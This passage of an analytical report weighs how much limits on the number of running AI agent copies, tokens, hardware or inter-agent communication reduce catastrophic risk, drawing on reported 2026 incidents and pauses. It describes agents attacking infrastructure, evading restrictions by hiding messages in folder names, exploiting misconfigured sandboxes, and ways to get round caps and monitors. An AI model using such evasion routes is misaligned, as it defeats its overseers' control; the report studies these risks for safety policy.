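The forecasts disagree less than these numbers suggest. AI 2027 has one of the lowest counts, but its copies think roughly 20 times as fast as a person in early 2027. Running nonstop, 300,000 of them put in as many hours of thought as 25 million people working 40 hours a week. AI 2027's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of 2027, but its detailed table gives 600,000.

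Christiano's number is the hardest to compare with the rest. Current hardware could run a billion instances only if the model were much smaller than the one in the example. His forecast assumes that AI research will first find ways to use computing power much more efficiently, so it depends more on the pace of progress than on the number of chips.

### Agents that companies report running

Companies have reported far smaller populations. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic may have been running others elsewhere, and the figure doesn't include its customers' agents.

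The 30,000 agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked one decision in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day, though a blocked action isn't necessarily misaligned.

Chip supply probably didn't limit the number to 30,000. By the formula, that many instances of the example model need about 3,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the hardware Anthropic was using in December 2025. A model ten times as large would need 2.5%. Anthropic could have run many more agents if it had found enough useful work for them and enough people to supervise it.

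Even 30,000 is a lot by the standards of AI research. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers were behind recent progress in AI. An agent on Anthropic's platform isn't equivalent to one of those researchers, since people still direct most of the work.

The best evidence on the number of agents running outside the AI companies comes from token counts. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a November 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use hundreds of models. Agents accounted for 80% of its tokens, or 130.9 trillion a week. If agents had written all of those tokens at 50 a second, about 4.3 million agents would have been running at any moment. But the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that over 85% of agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model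 had already processed. Excluding those tokens lowers the estimate to at most 650,000 agents, and it would be lower still if much of the remaining text was also input.

Most of these agents don't seem to work through the night or the weekend. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that economists at Ramp, a provider of company payment cards, looked at businesses' token use by day of the week. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for a seventh, or about 14%. Its share was 9.8% in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. The economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

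The OpenRouter data don't contradict this, because an agent that an employee starts on Monday morning counts as agent traffic but still follows the working week. Ramp's data also wouldn't include what AI companies run internally, but they are a reason not to assume that a business's agents run all 168 hours of the week. If Saturdays are like Sundays, Ramp's data suggest that businesses run almost three times as many instances at once on an average weekday as on a Sunday.

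### From instances to human workers

The number of human workers an instance is equivalent to depends on how fast it runs, how long it works and how much of its output is usable. The table compares one million instances, each running at 50 tokens a second, with people who work 40 hours a week and think at 380 words a minute, the speed Epoch AI uses. That thinking speed is about 8.3 tokens a second, so each instance writes six times as fast as a person thinks.

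| Assumptions | Workers equivalent to one million instances |
|---|---|
| Each token is worth a token of human thought, 40 hours a week | 6 million |
| The same, 168 hours a week | 25 million |
| 100,000 tokens replace an hour of human work, 168 hours a week | 7.6 million |
| 1 million tokens replace an hour of human work, 168 hours a week | 760,000 |
| The same, but half of the work is unusable | 380,000 |
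| The same, but only 40 hours a week | 90,000 |

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. The number of workers falls by a factor of about 280 from the second row to the last, although the number of instances stays the same.

Even the million instances in the last row can do only the kinds of work the model can already do. Someone may also have to check the results. If checking takes ten minutes for each hour's worth of work, the 760,000 worker equivalents in the fourth row would keep about 125,000 people busy.

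Forethought considers a much worse case, in which the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the thinking time needed to fall soon after such systems arrive, so the number of experts they could match could grow very quickly even on the same hardware.

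Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, converts chips directly into labour without counting instances. On tasks that models can already do, half an hour on an H100 replaces about one hour of expert work. At that rate, 4 million H100s replace 8 million people at any given moment, and the 20 million H100 equivalents that now exist would replace 40 million. If those chips ran nonstop, they would replace about 170 million people working 40 hours a week. Milkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly a billion.

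None of these conversions accounts for the diminishing returns from having many instances work on one hard problem, which Naam describes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*

### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

A fixed stock of chips can run more instances as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Three measures of this trend are easy to confuse, and only the last belongs in the formula for N.

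| Measure, for a fixed level of ability | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Price that customers pay | About 10-fold |
| Operations needed for training | About 3-fold |
| Operations needed to run the model | Perhaps 4-fold |

The price estimate comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so only part of this drop comes from progress in software.

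For training, Forethought cites an Epoch AI analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year (1.8 to 5.3). The analysis leaves out the improvements developers have made to models after their main training.

The computing power needed to run each instance matters most here, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Forethought assumed that it halves every six months, a 4-fold fall each year, as a compromise between the slower trend in training and the faster trend in prices. The only direct measurement it lists is for image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a model fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, or less than 2-fold a year. Language models may well have improved faster, but the 4-fold figure has not been measured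 directly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the AI population can grow 25-fold a year by combining a 10-fold yearly improvement in running efficiency with 2.5 times as much hardware. The 10-fold figure is the yearly fall in the price of running a model. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which also help companies buy more hardware, so the calculation probably counts some progress twice. The paper also gives a second argument for the 10-fold figure, based on how fast training has improved. If running efficiency improved 4-fold a year instead, the population would grow 10-fold a year. Over two years, one million instances would become 100 million at the lower growth rate and 625 million at the higher one. Either rate of efficiency improvement would weaken a fixed limit on hardware within a few years.

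Some companies have added hardware much faster than 2.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, or roughly 4-fold a year. If efficiency also improved 4-fold a year, the company could run about 17 times as many instances of a given model each year.

These rates are for a fixed level of ability, and developers often use the gains for something other than running more instances. They can train a larger model, let it reason for longer or run each instance faster. Instances of the newest model may therefore stay scarce even as companies become able to run vastly more instances of an older one.

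Lower prices don't guarantee that customers will use all of this capacity either. Freedom Bunker reports that businesses' spending on tokens through Ramp rose by 42% in July 2026 but by only 1.5% across August and September, even though their token use kept growing.

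## What a limit on instances or compute buys

Suppose a developer that could run 10,000 instances of a new model decides to run only 1,000. This reduces the risk of some kinds of harm more than others. The table compares the two cases, using the same illustrative assumptions as the earlier calculations.

| Kind of harm | Assumption | 10,000 instances | 1,000 instances | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
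| Separate rare failures | p is one in a million | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Separate common failures | p is one in 1,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 63% |
| Shared flaw | q is 1%, and flawed copies fail one time in 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Known threshold | N* is 5,000 | Enough | Not enough | None |
| Known threshold | N* is 500 | Enough | Enough | 100% |
| Unknown threshold | Median N* is 10,000 | 50% | 31% | 62% |

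The first three rows give the chance of at least one failure in a day. The last three show whether there are enough instances to finish a harmful job in the 10 days before people respond. The instances would still have to attempt the job and succeed.

The first two rows assume that the cap also reduces the total work. The 63% figure for common failures applies to harms where the first failure does nearly all the damage. The expected number of failures still falls tenfold, and if only a tiny fraction of failures lead to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe falls tenfold too.

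If the shared flaw is present, the cap still cuts the number of failures from about 100 a day to about ten.

A shared flaw can also make many instances pursue the same harmful aim. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw and the threshold is unknown, the chance that the flaw exists and there are enough instances to reach the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.31%. The shared-flaw row therefore covers harms that a single flawed instance can cause, and the threshold rows cover harms that need cooperation. To halve the 50% in the last row, the developer would have to cut the number of instances to about 450.

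### Weighting the rows

We can estimate how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from each kind of harm when 10,000 instances are running. Multiplying each share by the corresponding figure in the last column of the table, then adding the results, gives the share of the total risk that remains. Simply averaging the percentages for 1,000 instances would make no sense, because they describe different events.

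Suppose 70% of the risk comes from separate rare failures, 20% from a shared flaw and 10% from a harm with an unknown threshold. The cap leaves 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.62, or about 33%, of the risk, so it removes 67%. The next table compares this with two other sets of weights.

| Main source of risk | Separate rare failures | Shared flaw | Unknown threshold | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
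| Separate failures | 70% | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Shared flaw | 10% | 70% | 20% | 17% |
| Threshold | 10% | 20% | 70% | 36% |

Someone who finds all three equally plausible, and thinks the total risk is the same in each, can average the results and estimate that the cap removes 40% of the risk. If risk were proportional to the number of instances, the estimate would be 90%.

The weights are judgements, since nobody has measured how much of the risk of catastrophe comes from each source. In the Hugging Face attack, almost all the attackers ran on one model and joined for similar reasons, which is a reason not to put most of the weight on separate failures. But the attack fell short of a catastrophe, which could have a different mix of causes.

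### What a developer can limit

A developer can limit the number of instances, the tokens they produce, the hardware they run on or the communication between them, but each limit still allows something else to increase.

| Limit on | How to measure it | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Count the contexts running at one moment | Uncounted sub-agents, faster copies, longer runs |
| Tokens | Meter output per second or per day | Models that achieve more with each token |
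| Hardware | Count chips, or the operations they can perform | More efficient software, hidden chips |
| Communication | List the channels through which instances can pass text | Shared services, outside websites, stored files |

The effect of a cap on instances depends heavily on where the developer counts them. If a cap of 1,000 applies to user sessions and each session can start 100 sub-agents, as Kimi K2.5 can, up to 101,000 instances may be running. The servers that run the model keep a separate cache for each context, so counting there would include the sub-agents.

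A cap on instances also gives the developer a reason to make each one faster. AI 2027's hypothetical chips can run instances 30 times as fast if they run far fewer at once. With a returns exponent λ of 0.5, a thousand of these fast instances would do as much on a joint project as 900,000 slow ones, because extra speed adds no coordination losses. For harms with a threshold, the cap would be almost useless unless it also limited speed.

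Running agents for longer has a similar effect to running more of them. According to OpenAI, agents with very large reasoning budgets were the main drivers of the July incident. A cap on how many agents run at once would not have limited those budgets.

A token limit covers both speed and reasoning, but the work done per token varies between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Astra model as significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A token limit set for Sol would therefore allow more hacking with Astra.

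Caps that apply to each developer separately don't limit the total. If ten developers each run 1,000 instances, 10,000 are running, and the chance of a rare, independent failure among them is back at 1%. A harm that requires many instances to act together is less likely than if one developer ran all 10,000, because instances at different companies would have to find each other and cooperate. They might do so through public websites, as agents did on GitHub in the AISI tests.

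A developer's own limits also stop working once someone else has the weights. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that restrictions on access require the developer to keep control of the model, and that they are largely unenforceable for openly released models. A thief could run as many instances as their stolen or rented hardware allowed. A limit on hardware is the only kind that would still apply, and it would require the authorities to know where the chips were.

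### Limits on hardware

Chips are easier to count than instances, but the number of instances each chip can run keeps rising. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls fivefold a year, hardware that runs 1,000 instances today will run 5,000 after one year and 25,000 after two. The fivefold rate is an illustration, between the fourfold and tenfold rates researchers have used.

A fixed compute cap would therefore allow 25 times as many instances after two years. If better models also halved the work needed for a harmful job over those two years, and λ were 0.5, the threshold N* would fall to a quarter, and the ratio of allowed instances to the threshold would rise a hundredfold. Regulators would have to cut the permitted hardware by 80% every year to keep the number of instances constant.

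In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency to oversee both the training and the running of AI, with hardware that reports how much computation it performs. In principle, the agency could make up for better algorithms by lowering the limit, but owners would have to stop using chips they had already paid for, year after year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-developed proposal for limiting hardware. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more combined computing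 power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities.

The treaty is designed to stop more dangerous models from being trained, so it would allow monitored facilities to keep running existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use too, which would take more invasive measures. The draft is therefore poorly suited to controlling a dangerous model that already exists.

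Under the 16-chip limit, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can still run about 160 instances, according to the formula for N with the same example model and 10% utilisation. If efficiency improves fivefold each year, the same cluster could run 4,000 after two years, and a group that rented or stole a hundred such clusters could run 400,000.

Scher and colleagues recognise a similar problem with training. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep up, inspectors would have to lower the size of the smallest cluster they monitor from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and eventually they might have to monitor consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft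 would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a step they call regrettable but necessary.

Hardware could also limit each chip to exchanging data quickly with only a few others. This would make large training runs much harder, because they need fast links among thousands of chips. But it would hardly affect cooperation between instances, which need only exchange text. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces roughly 200 bytes a second. Ten thousand of them could post everything they wrote to a shared message board at about 2 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection can handle.

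### Isolating instances or reducing them

Isolating instances means preventing them from passing anything to one another. This can reduce the risk of harms that need cooperation much more than a cap can. It doesn't reduce the risk from separate failures or from a flaw that leads one instance to cause harm by itself.

In the illustration with an unknown threshold, a single instance has a 2.3% chance of being enough to do the job. If the job is equally hard for every instance, 10,000 isolated instances still have a 2.3% chance, because each faces the same job alone. A connected group of 1,000 has a 31% chance.

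Isolation can fail, though. Suppose that if one instance breaks through the barrier, all the others can communicate too, and the chance for 10,000 instances returns to 50%. Isolating 10,000 instances is then still safer than running 1,000 connected ones if the isolation fails less than about 60% of the time.

Isolation is also more likely to fail with more instances, because each one may try to break through the barrier. The table compares a weak barrier, which each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking through, with a strong one, where the chance is 1 in a million.

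| Instances | Connected | Weak isolation | Strong isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 32% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 5% | 2.3% |

When the barrier is weak, the two measures work much better together than either does alone. Reducing the number of instances adds almost nothing when the barrier is strong. But if the barrier has a weakness every copy would find, even a small number of instances would get through.

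OpenAI's barriers in July were weak. After the company rebuilt the package store, agents got around the new restrictions by hiding messages in folder names. Anthropic reports stronger results for its own test environments. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors searched transcripts of the company's recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find models exploiting sandboxes that staff had set up incorrectly, so a barrier can fail even if no instance is able to break it.

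Isolating instances also means losing the benefits of teamwork. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models can start a small number of sub-agents, which communicate through an official tool. Developers could allow such teams within a task but block communication between tasks. In the illustration, isolated teams of ten have a 7% chance of being enough to cause a catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for single instances and 50% for a connected group of 10,000.

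All these figures assume that the job is equally hard for every isolated instance or team. If some have much easier targets than others, 10,000 isolated instances may include one whose target is easy enough for it to succeed alone. Running fewer instances reduces that chance, which isolation can't do.

### Limits on use

O'Brien and colleagues proposed limits on how often people can use a model as one of several ways to respond to danger after release. A developer could set a hard cap on:

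- the number of function calls (requests to other software) that a model makes in a given time
- the number of prompts it receives in a given time
- the number of people who use it
- the number of applications built on it

None of these caps directly limits how many instances run at once. The average number running equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each one runs. If a developer accepts 100 prompts an hour and each takes 36 seconds, an average of one instance runs at a time. If each prompt instead starts an agent that works for 10 hours, the average is 1,000. A cap on prompts set for chatbots therefore allows many more instances at once when users switch to agents.

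One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how such a cap might work. A company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Agents based on its model then take part in a political destabilisation campaign, and others work together to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after adding other restrictions and tracking.

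Limits on public access may come too late, because companies use new models internally first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) says that governance of internal use "appears absent". It recommends testing for models that secretly pursue their own goals, restricting who can use the most advanced systems and for what, and creating two internal bodies to oversee their use.

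Developers' published safety policies mostly describe when they would stop deploying or developing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to do so if dangerous abilities appear before adequate protections are ready. These commitments reduce the permitted number of instances to zero in that case and set no limit otherwise.

Even these commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic's current policy includes a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat them as hard commitments, though it does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that they tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance. Seven of the twelve scored zero for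 involving internal auditors. A limit on instances would have little value under such a policy unless someone independent checked the count.

Neither OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face attack nor Anthropic's August account of its safety changes sets a maximum number of instances. The limits in *Deployment Corrections* apply to calls, prompts, users and applications, and those in MIRI's draft treaty apply to training and hardware. Companies may have limits that they haven't published.

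### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It had separately delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes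 this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

Anthropic had slowed part of its work earlier. By the spring, it was creating new training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its set of tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal evaluations too. It also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. By 31 August, most of this work had resumed.

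These pauses stopped particular kinds of work completely, and the companies would resume only with better protections. They did not restart with permanently fewer instances. A pause by itself removes little risk over a year. If running no instances for two weeks prevents all failures during that time, the expected number of separate failures for the year falls by about 4%. But if the company uses those two weeks to make each instance ten times less likely to fail, the expected number falls by about 90%.

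OpenAI has some evidence that it made its models safer in the meantime. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself and covered only one kind of temptation, so the result doesn't show how Astra would behave in other situations. Astra could also have a failure rate too low for the test to detect.

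OpenAI also wants to stop dangerous activity faster. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's technical report says the company was still building a way to stop tests when staff don't respond, although Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic.

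A faster response can reduce the risk more than a cap. In the illustration with an unknown threshold, stopping 10,000 connected instances after one day instead of ten days lowers the chance that they reach the threshold from 50% to 16%. Cutting their number tenfold lowers it only to 31%. Response time matters more than the number of instances in this example because λ is below 1. But a faster response helps only if the monitor notices the activity.

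### The case for a cap

A cap on instances or compute can work even when nobody knows a model's goals or detects its misbehavior. Monitoring and alignment training could both fail against a model that hides its goals, but a cap enforced outside the model's control would still hold. Even if the cap removes only 17% of the risk, that may be risk that other measures would leave in place.

A cap can also stop the amount of AI work from outgrowing the capacity to check it. The table at the start of this section assumes that the quality of oversight stays the same as the number of instances changes. That assumption can fail. At Anthropic, for example, staff sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training for longer. If more instances mean less careful checking of each one, p rises with N, and a cap reduces risk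 by more than the table shows.

A cap may be most useful at the start of a release, when the developer knows least about the model. Suppose a model has a shared flaw that makes each instance fail on one day in 100. Three hundred instances have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure on the first day, and the developer can then withdraw the model before 10,000 instances are running. The cap limits the total damage and may keep the number of instances below a threshold, though it doesn't prevent the first failure. A cap wouldn't work if the model behaved well until many copies were running, or if the flaw needed a rare trigger.

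### The case against a cap

A cap may remove a larger share of useful work than of harmful work. Most customers give instances separate tasks, so a tenfold cut in instances removes 90% of that work. The same cut would reduce a misaligned group's output by only 68% if its instances worked on a single joint project with a λ of 0.5.

Monitoring can reduce output much less than the cap would. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. If hardware is the limit, monitoring every instance would reduce the number running from 10,000 to about 8,300. The lost output would be less than a fifth of what would be lost under the cap.

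Some of the work lost to a limit would be defensive. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Redwood Research says OpenAI gave it and METR unusually high usage limits so that they could analyse the July attack quickly. With only a tenth as many instances, the six-day analysis might have taken two months.

Exemptions could protect such work, but someone has to decide who qualifies. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to admit more defenders later. It warned that its safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. O'Brien and colleagues add that shutting down a model that other industries rely on could cause serious economic damage or cost lives. A low cap becomes harder to impose the longer customers have depended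 on a large number of instances.

A developer that limits itself may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced models, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. A cap on instances would create similar competitive pressure if it slowed a company's research.

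Anthropic now wants governments and companies to agree on an externally verifiable way to slow AI development together. An industry-wide cap on instances would need the same kind of agreement, along with a common definition of an instance. Without that definition, companies could technically comply by running fewer, faster copies.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies do so by choice or because they have to. A cap could follow the same principle instead of being fixed, starting low and rising only after tests of isolation, monitoring and the model's behaviour. Nobody would have to guess a safe number in advance, but companies under commercial pressure would still have a reason to declare the tests passed too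 early.
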